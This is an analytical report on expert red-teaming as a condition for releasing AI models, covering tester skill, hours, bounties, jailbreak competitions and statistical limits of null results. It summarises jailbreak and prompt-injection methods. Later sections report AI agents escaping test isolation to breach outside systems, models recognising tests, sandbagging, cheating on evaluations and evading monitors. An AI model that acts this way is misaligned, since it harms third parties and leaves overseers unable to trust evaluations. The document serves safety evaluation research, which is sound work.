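The task testers are given matters as well as the topic. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone has asked whether a user could act on it. A tester who stops there may overstate the danger, because the content may be useless. If she instead has to obtain every answer needed to make a weapon, the model can pass even though she obtained all but one, and a bare "pass" would not show this.

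### Biologists, jailbreakers or both

Anthropic's 2023 clause pairs specialists in the threat with prompt engineers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when testers know jailbreaks but not the domain.

Li and colleagues used experienced testers from the data company Scale AI. The vast majority had already attacked at least three leading language models before release, but only a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. A typical success on general harmful requests took them about 15 minutes. The researchers then gave them 43 biosecurity questions and a model that had undergone "unlearning", a treatment meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The testers struggled to make progress in 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the limit and stopped the experiment after 240 hours in total,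 or between five and six hours per question.

The testers still beat all six automated attacks combined, by 25.6 percentage points. But their success rate was lower than any they had achieved on general requests, and Li and colleagues suspect that recovering highly technical knowledge takes expertise in the field. The evidence for that is weak, because the two experiments used different questions, defences and grading, and the researchers warn against comparing the rates. It is still a reason to doubt a test in which jailbreakers working without experts in the field find nothing.

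A panel made up only of biologists has the opposite weakness, since a biologist who does not know how to get past a refusal may give up early. In both cases the missing skill makes the product look safer than it is. Biological expertise is also needed to judge whether a model's insights are novel, which counting successful jailbreaks cannot show. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 as finding that the model multiplies a researcher's efforts but does not produce truly novel insights.

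Government testers have combined skills too. CAISI, a testing centre within the US standards institute NIST, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI, the CAISI team had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agent security, and looked for previously unidentified vulnerabilities.

The supply of suitable people may shrink. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is and more effort to break the safeguards. They also mention that testers chosen from a small field often have research or business interests, and that early access to a model gives them a head start on their competitors.

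### Hours and pay

Anthropic's standard of "many dozens of hours" per topic does not specify how to divide the time. A total of 150 hours could mean one expert working for about four weeks or 15 experts working ten hours each, and the total alone does not show which. A single expert has time to learn how the product tends to behave and to build a long attack. Fifteen experts bring more ideas but may run out of time before any of them follows one through.

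A short time limit also makes successful attacks look faster on average, because it excludes those that would have taken longer. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, each tester had at most 30 minutes per request, and successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. No payment depends on the result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a firm hoping for another contract still has a reason to please the company. Flat pay also gives testers no financial reason to keep going when their attempts fail. Public competitions pay for successes instead, which rewards persistence but draws people towards whichever target looks easiest.

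The contracts also affect what the public learns. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. According to the contract excerpts it has published, anything an assessor produces with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. Several assessors have published detailed reports under these terms, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI refused permission for others.

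### What the testers can see and use

Testers may get an early version of the model or the finished product. Early testing leaves time for fixes, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that its findings may be obsolete by release because the developer has since added safeguards or made the model more capable. Late testing examines the product people will use, but it happens when the developer is least able to change it.

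OpenAI reports that its assessors in cybersecurity and biosafety tested models with and without safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it also gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, and had them try biological scenarios they devised themselves. The specialists scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this exercise from red-teaming because the exercise measures the model's ability and doesn't test its safeguards. A release report could therefore truthfully state that experts had tested a model for biological risk, even if none of them had tried to get past its safeguards.

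Testers also do better when they know how the safeguards work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured this for a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Their automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about the defence and 95 per cent with full knowledge of it. They recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence. This is useful even if real attackers do not have those details at first, because employees leave, documents leak, and a defence that works only while it stays secret may fail suddenly.

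Some of OpenAI's assessors could read the model's chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. This helps them catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. A tester who sees only final answers could mistake sandbagging for a lack of ability.

Testers can also miss weaknesses because of how they access the model. An API lets them automate attacks, while the consumer product shows them what ordinary users see. Testers who use only the chat window will miss attacks that need thousands of attempts. Released weights pose a harder problem because they lack most of the safeguards that surround a hosted product.

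OpenAI faced that problem with gpt-oss, its models with published weights. It tried to make them dangerous through further training, to estimate the worst that a malicious person could do. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its procedure in response and explained why when it rejected their advice. The review was useful, but the assessors only checked OpenAI's test and did not run their own.

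The last choice is how much time to leave between the test and the release. Red-teamers working on an early DALL-E system found a category of requests that got past the filters for sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before deploying the system. If the test had been scheduled for the final week, OpenAI would have had to either delay the release or deploy the system with a known flaw. Developers also keep changing products after release, so a pass applies only to the version tested and is weak evidence about the next one.

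The table compares Anthropic's 2023 standard with its own exercise of that year, described earlier, and with OpenAI's later practice.

| Design choice | Anthropic's 2023 standard for ASL-3 models | Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity exercise | OpenAI's outside testing, as described in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | World-class specialists in the threat, with prompt engineers | Top biosecurity experts | Varies: subject specialists, academic groups, testing organisations |
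| Time | At least many dozens of hours per topic | More than 150 hours on one topic | No minimum given |
| Safeguards | On | Monitoring and enforcement tools absent | On or off, depending on the question |
| Form of access | Every form the developer deploys | A special interface | API, consumer product or feedback platform |

Anthropic's exercise met the later standard on hours and probably on expertise, but without the monitoring and enforcement tools it would not have counted as a test of the deployment. OpenAI's approach is more flexible, which suits a company that tests image generators and voice products as well as models with knowledge of biology, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular test was thorough. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks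 it uncovers.

### Skilled people against automated attacks

Specialists are expensive, but in 2024 they clearly did better than a program or a standard list of attacks. Li and colleagues tested four defences built on a small Llama 3 model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set. Up to three people tried each request independently. Human reviewers and a language model then checked their successes.

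For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. Against three of the defences, people succeeded 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more often than the six attacks combined. Against the fourth, a commercial product, people succeeded 70.4 per cent of the time, although its developers had reported no successful automated attacks. That product had also done better than one of its rivals in automated tests, but people found it easier to break.

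The two sides differed in more than skill. People could hold a conversation with the model, while the programs had one message each, and more than nine in ten of the human successes took more than one turn. However, two of the programs could inspect the model's internals, which the people could not. The study also had no comparison group of unskilled people. It therefore shows that experienced testers beat the programs of 2024, but not how much of the margin came from experience.

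Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported success rate of attacks on most of them was near zero. The team raised that rate above 90 per cent for most of the defences by tailoring its attacks to each one and using large amounts of computing power. An attack that adapted to one defence succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a fixed set of attacks.

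The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the participants as a group succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result is strong evidence for employing many people but weaker evidence that any one expert would outdo the automated search.

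Most of these defences were research prototypes, so the numbers do not carry over to the layered safeguards of a commercial chatbot. The finding about adaptation probably does, because once a defence is public, an attacker can study it and try something that is not on an older list of attacks.

Fixed attacks are still useful for routine evaluation, where the aim is to compare dozens of models cheaply. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that measures whether models' refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, with more sophisticated ones planned for later versions. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and models with published weights without any safety classifiers. A high score on such an index is a reasonable minimum, but the evidence from Nasr and colleagues suggests it would be a poor criterion for deciding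 whether to release a model that must withstand determined attackers.

### What public competitions add

Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI models, ran a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Entrants tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specified ways, and the winners shared $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes against 22 models.

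That works out at one success for every 29 attempts, and less than $3 in prize money per success. The low success rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because attacks that took a large crowd many attempts to find took very few to reuse. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks, most models produced nearly every target behaviour within ten tries. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

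*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition, in which 464 participants made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. NIST notes that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A developer with a robust model will therefore find little by reusing attacks collected from weaker models, and needs people who can break the robust one.

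Gray Swan has since held these contests regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it held rounds of the prompt-injection contest in late 2025, in early 2026, and in April, June, July and August 2026. A three-week public bounty on finished agent products followed.

Gray Swan also uses attacks from its competitions in fixed tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. In reports from November 2026, the figure for biological weapons was 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The figures for chemical weapons were 1.4 and 5.7 per cent, respectively.

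An attacker can try more than once, so a small chance of success per attempt adds up. If every attempt had an independent 2.9 per cent chance, 24 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may never succeed, an attacker may learn from each refusal, and a company may ban the account before the twenty-fourth try, while some attempts that do break the safeguards don't yield a useful answer.

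The tracker contains some of the best evidence that testers differ in ability. Of 4,508 competitors, who made 5.7 million attempts, only 1,179 (about 26 per cent) ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The success rate reflects persistence as well as skill, since someone who typed three messages and left counts as a failure. Even so, if a developer picked four of these competitors at random, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that none had ever broken a model. A developer can avoid that risk by choosing people with a record of breaking models, which matters more for this purpose than a doctorate.

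### Has automated red-teaming caught up?

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a result that reverses the earlier ones. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid success, and the defending models earned one for resisting attacks while still doing their tasks, so both sides improved together. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this kind.

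It then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. In a separate trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to cut a price sharply, order an expensive item for resale at 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

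OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on a model that was no longer its newest, and does not describe the human testers' experience or how long they had. But the gap is so wide that better testers would probably have narrowed it and still not have closed it. At least for prompt injection, the claim that people find what programs miss now needs new evidence.

It is much less certain whether the result extends to weapons. A program can easily check whether an agent cancelled an order, so it can give the attacking model millions of reliable rewards. For a biological question, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct and useful, which takes an expert to judge. An automated grader could replace the expert, but Nasr and colleagues warn that such graders can be manipulated. An attacking model trained with a poor grader might learn to extract answers that only look dangerous.

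OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is an improvement against GPT-Red, but a different attacker, or a person with a new idea, might succeed more often because the model was not trained on their attacks. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

In the neighbouring field of network security, Jones (2025) reports in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that purpose-built AI agents outperformed most of the professionals they competed with, at a fraction of the cost. The task was to find weaknesses in a live company-style network, and the results, like those of prompt injection, are fairly easy to verify.

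*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends relying mainly on automated testing and saving human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. Gaikwad instead thinks that programs are better at searching a fixed list of harms, while people who know the places where a product will be used are better at noticing what the list omits. His own results support the first claim more than the second, because he found the leaks in other languages with an automated pipeline on a laptop, although a person had to think of trying Yoruba.

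Anthropic's goal is for its internal red-teamers to beat the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. This is a better target than a number of hours because it measures what the testers find. But a bounty with small prizes and few entrants would be easy to beat, so outsiders would need to know who took part, how long both sides had and whether they attacked the same version of the model.

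When a model's release depends on a test for biological misuse, the decisive comparison would be between an automated attacker and a biologist paired with a jailbreak specialist. Both sides would attack the same finished product for the same amount of time, and experts would grade the answers without knowing which side had produced them. None of the studies above made this comparison, so a developer that replaces its specialists with an automated attacker is relying on results from tasks that are easier to score.

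### When a test reaches real systems

A cyber test needs a capable model, weak safeguards and a realistic target, and that combination is dangerous if the model can escape the test environment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

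The evaluation organisation METR investigated a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and it temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

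Outside testers bring the same hazard. Newsquawk's *OpenAI says two external testing partners identified new cybersecurity incidents* reports that OpenAI said it would review the scope and safeguards of third-party testing. Narrower tests would be safer but would show less about what an attacker could do with the model.

In biology, the equivalent danger is a leak, because a jailbreak that a tester writes down for the developer would be just as useful to anyone who stole the report. Developers can limit who sees the findings, but that makes the findings harder for outsiders to check.

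When expert red-teaming is a condition for release, a halt in testing also delays the release, because testing can't resume until the experts can attack the model safely.

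## What does it prove when the experts fail?

Anthropic's 2023 clause allows a model's release when experts try to get dangerous help from it and fail. They may fail because the safeguards are strong, or because they lacked the time or skill to find a weakness. Both cases look the same in a release report, so the failure means little unless the reader knows how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

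Suppose a product has a flaw that testers find, on average, once every 1,000 hours of work. A 100-hour test has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The chance falls to about 37 per cent for a 1,000-hour test and 5 per cent for a 3,000-hour test.

### The rule of three

If none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of success per trial is about 3/*n*.

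If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, the experiment would produce at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time.

If each hour of red-teaming counts as one trial and experts work for 3,000 hours without breaking the model, the upper bound is one break per 1,000 hours. If real attackers then spend 100,000 hours on the released product, anywhere from zero to about 100 breaks would be consistent with the test, because the rule gives an upper limit rather than a best guess.

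The experts would have to try and fail for 300,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150 people, to bring the limit down to one break in those 100,000 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported tests of a few thousand hours.

### Why attackers are not independent trials

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another, but neither assumption holds when people attack a model.

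Attackers differ in skill. Suppose 1 per cent of them can break a product within ten hours and the rest never will. If a developer recruits 20 testers at random from the same population and pays each for 150 hours, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them has the skill. The developer will therefore probably get a null result from 3,000 hours of testing, although about 100 of the next 10,000 attackers can break the product. More hours from the same 20 people would not help, because the sample size is the number of testers. Twenty failures are consistent with up to about 14 per cent of attackers succeeding.

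Attackers also learn as they go. If a weakness takes 80 hours of practice to find, 30 people working 100 hours each may find it, but 3,000 people working one hour each will not.

Sharing matters even more, because it makes the first break far more important than the number of breaks. If attackers spent 100,000 hours a year and found one break per 1,000 hours, they would find the first after about four days on average. If the finder publishes it, others can copy it until the developer fixes the product.

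Attacks also continue after release, with techniques unknown at the time of the test. But the developer can watch for them, ban accounts and fix weaknesses, and most real attackers are less skilled than hired experts. The true risk may therefore be higher or lower than the rule suggests. The rule is most useful as a check on large claims from small tests.

### The first bounty on Anthropic's classifiers

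Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually full public record of testers failing to break them and later succeeding. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules (the "constitution") about what is allowed and forbidden. In the original design, one classifier screens what the user types, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off.

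*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bug bounty. Anthropic received 800 applications through the bounty company HackerOne and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its rubric score was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards.

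Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got all ten answers. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. From usage logs and the testers' own reports, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the work took 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate, and their headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is close to the bottom of the range. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,100 hours using the low estimate, or one per 1,600 hours using the central one. If each tester counts as one trial, up to 1.6 per cent of similar testers might have succeeded.

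The null result also depended partly on Anthropic's judgements about how to define success and grade answers. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain, and a stricter reviewer might have counted some of the nine. The researchers reply, reasonably, that many of these reports exploited the grading, for instance with long answers that earned marks by volume. When they required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

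One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let testers receive a little more of an answer after the classifier had flagged it, and they did not count the report against the classifiers. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but Anthropic's 2023 clause tests the whole deployment. Under that clause, the bug would matter as much as any other weakness, because an attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

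The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's public service, which made it easier to defend but too restrictive to sell. Anthropic built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. But the bounty participants had not attacked that version, so their failure was not direct evidence about it.

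### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's title, describes a later public test. From 3 to 10 February 2025, the company let anyone try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours.

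Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close to doing so. It paid the four winners $55,000.

If Anthropic had scheduled five days instead of seven, it would have reported a second null result. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to the news site The Decoder. Four days later, the company confirmed one.

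The challenge's result is consistent with the bounty's. At the upper bounds given above, 3,700 hours could have produced two or three universal jailbreaks, and the challenge produced one, or two counting the borderline case. The result was surprising because people had taken the bounty's failure to find any to mean that none were likely to be found.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told entrants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated its defences. Both points are sound, but they concern how much use an attacker could make of a jailbreak, and the safeguards still had a universal weakness.

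### The successor systems of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports on four later rounds of red-teaming, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Testers again had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In the paper's table, only attacks that got all eight answered count as universal.

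| System tested | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty; some by experts outside it |
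| Production version, which also reads the guarded model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

The system in the third row has both a null result and a positive one. The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, so the system would have met a release condition that relied on the bounty alone. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote.

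The production version refuses only 0.05 per cent of real traffic and is far more practical than the 2025 prototype. It withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but that is less than half the effort of the first bounty, so the null result is weaker evidence. By the rule of three, it is consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

The comparison with the last generation is also less certain than the table suggests. Testers found universal jailbreaks in that system at a rate of four per 695,000 queries. If the production version were equally vulnerable, and the queries were independent, testers would have had about a 32 per cent chance of finding none in 198,000 queries. The evidence of progress on high-risk vulnerabilities is stronger but not conclusive, because at the old rate testers would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

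Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the last two systems. They replaced half the questions, raised the reward for universal attacks and gave testers sample questions with their rubrics. Most of these changes should have helped the testers, which makes the low counts more impressive. But the new questions may have been harder or easier, and the systems guarded different models.

A month after that paper, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic now plans for such failures. One of its risk reports has a section on threats from highly effective universal jailbreaks that are already public, and another on whether such jailbreaks have been available and how they were fixed.

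The sequence suggests that a null result is best read as evidence of how much effort and money a successful attack takes. Certain people, offered up to $35,000 and working for a certain number of hours, did not find a way through. Others with better tools, more time or more to gain may find one, as happened twice in this series. The null results are therefore better evidence that a lone student would fail than that a well-funded team would.

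### Expert hours as an alternative to pass or fail

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A pass mark of "no universal jailbreak" would therefore have failed them all without distinguishing the weakest from the strongest. If nearly every system breaks eventually, testers can instead report how long each one took to break.

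Systems do differ in how long an expert needs to break them. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long.

The gain was uneven. UK AISI found that the same model was often much easier to jailbreak in areas other than biological misuse, and that basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. The institute's red-team lead says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak the latest models from different companies. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

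The institute's newest published figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what appears to be the same test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the updates worked.

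The seven-hour result concerned biology and the six-hour one concerned cybersecurity, where defences have generally been weaker, so the difference does not show that safeguards got worse. UK AISI does not seem to have published a comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026.

A developer could make this measure a condition for release by requiring, for example, that several named experts each work at least 40 hours before any of them succeeds. It could also use the hours in a risk estimate such as the one by Clymer and colleagues, which depends on how much safeguards delay an attacker. Three difficulties would remain.

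The time experts take to break a system reflects how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, but later users may need only minutes to repeat it. The ten-minute jailbreak in UK AISI's comparison used a weakness that was already public. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the stronger system might also be breakable in ten minutes until its developer fixed the weakness.

An average over successful attacks also leaves out the testers who failed. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production version took its finder 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. The first figure is a rough guide to how long a capable individual might need, and the second to how much work a group does for each successful attack. A good report would give both figures, along with the hours spent by each tester who gave up.

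Hours of testing are also harder to interpret when programs carry out the attacks, since a hundred copies can run at once. OpenAI counts attempts instead of hours in some of its automated tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attacks, and plots the success rate as *n* grows. This is more informative than a single refusal rate, such as the 91.5 per cent that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports for GPT-6 Astra in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the curve covers only the model's own refusals, because OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that guard the public product.

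The number of hours or attempts doesn't measure how useful the answers were, and some jailbreaks evidently reduce accuracy much more than others. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks, its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. UK AISI reports that its own universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as an unprotected model's.

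### The GPT-5 jailbreak claims

GPT-5 is a popular example of red-teaming that failed. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, and a spokesperson said that people inside and outside the company had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming it. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day.

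Two of the groups, NeuralTrust and Tenable, published examples of the model explaining how to make a Molotov cocktail. The third, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the model 13.6 per cent for safety without a safety-related system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) and 57.1 per cent with a basic one. All three are security companies and had an interest in finding something quickly, but the published examples are specific enough to take seriously.

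They show that GPT-5's refusals were easy to get around on at least one dangerous subject, but not that the model would have failed a test for catastrophic misuse. A Molotov cocktail can kill people, but it cannot cause the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, and a would-be attacker can learn to make one without a model. To show that GPT-5 failed such a test, someone would have had to get accurate, detailed help with a far more destructive weapon, despite any extra safeguards OpenAI had placed on that subject.

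*State of Jailbreaks* suggests that this pattern arises because companies concentrate their defences on a few categories of misuse. A release report can therefore accurately describe a model as robust in those categories while users quickly obtain and post harmful answers on other subjects.

The figure of 5,000 hours is weaker evidence than it seems, both for OpenAI and for its critics. It measures how much testing was done but not what the testing found, and SC Media does not report how the hours were divided among subjects. If only 50 of them went to incendiaries, the public attacks were the first serious test of that subject. The total is also tiny compared with the use of a popular chatbot. If 100,000 people each spend three minutes trying to break it, they will spend 5,000 hours in total.

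### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption may be false if the model can tell it is being tested.

Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort. Forkast does not describe the tests. A model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and still answer as it would have otherwise. But a model cannot adapt to a test that it does not recognise, so a high figure removes one reason to think that the model behaved as it normally would.

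OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, when it revised the system card's section on the model's own conduct. It wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on test recognition and the limits of its monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when testers instructed it to evade its monitors. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

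In its 2025 report, UK AISI similarly confirmed that models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had not seen a model do so unprompted. In April 2026, it reported that an AI agent inside an isolated test environment had worked out the institute's name and inferred an operator's identity, despite countermeasures. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating would normally make a model look more capable than it is, so scores can be misleadingly high as well as misleadingly low.

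These findings weaken some red-teaming results more than others. A successful jailbreak is valid evidence whether or not the model detected the test, because the tester has obtained the dangerous answer. Failed jailbreaks are somewhat less reliable evidence, since a model might refuse more firmly when it detects signs of red-teaming. The effect is probably small when testers use the ordinary product, where a red-teamer's messages look much like a real attacker's. It should be even smaller for separate classifiers, which assess the text regardless of whether the model they guard detects a test.

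Tests of what a model can do with its safeguards off are the most vulnerable to sandbagging, because it can look like a lack of skill. UK AISI has tried to tell the two apart by reading models' outputs and by training detectors on their internal activity, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model and a more complex task. Under a policy like Anthropic's of 2023, a model that hid a dangerous skill would be judged to be below the capability threshold, so its developer would have no duty to put it through expert red-teaming at the ASL-3 standard.

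## Which company policies make release depend on the findings?

Anthropic made passing expert red-teaming a condition of release in 2023, kept a looser form of it in 2024 and 2025, and dropped it in February 2026. Four other large developers have comparable policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. In each, the company lists dangerous abilities and describes what it will do about a model that has them. None of the five companies lets a failed expert test alone decide whether it releases a model, because someone in the company must first decide what the failure means.

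The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, with the other companies' 2025 policies. OpenAI changed its procedures in 2026 and the others may have revised theirs, so those four columns may not match what the companies require in December 2026.

| Part of a gate | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
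|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Red-teaming and bug bounties, run continually | Tests of the model's abilities, then of its safeguards | Tests of the model's abilities, then of its safeguards | Assessment against specified catastrophic scenarios | Benchmarks of restricted requests |
| Pass criterion fixed in advance | None for red-teaming | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The safety case is adequate | Risk is moderate or lower | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |
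| Consequence of failing | Delay, but only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No deployment of a model at the High level | No release of a model at a critical capability level | No release; at critical risk, development stops | The model misses the company's criterion for deployment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on advice | A corporate governance body | Senior decision-makers | The company itself |
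| Exceptions | Arguments about marginal risk | A rival's release, under conditions | Adoption may depend on other developers | Only help that existing tools do not give counts | Expected benefits may outweigh measured risks |
| Does a failed expert test alone block release? | No | No | No | No | No |

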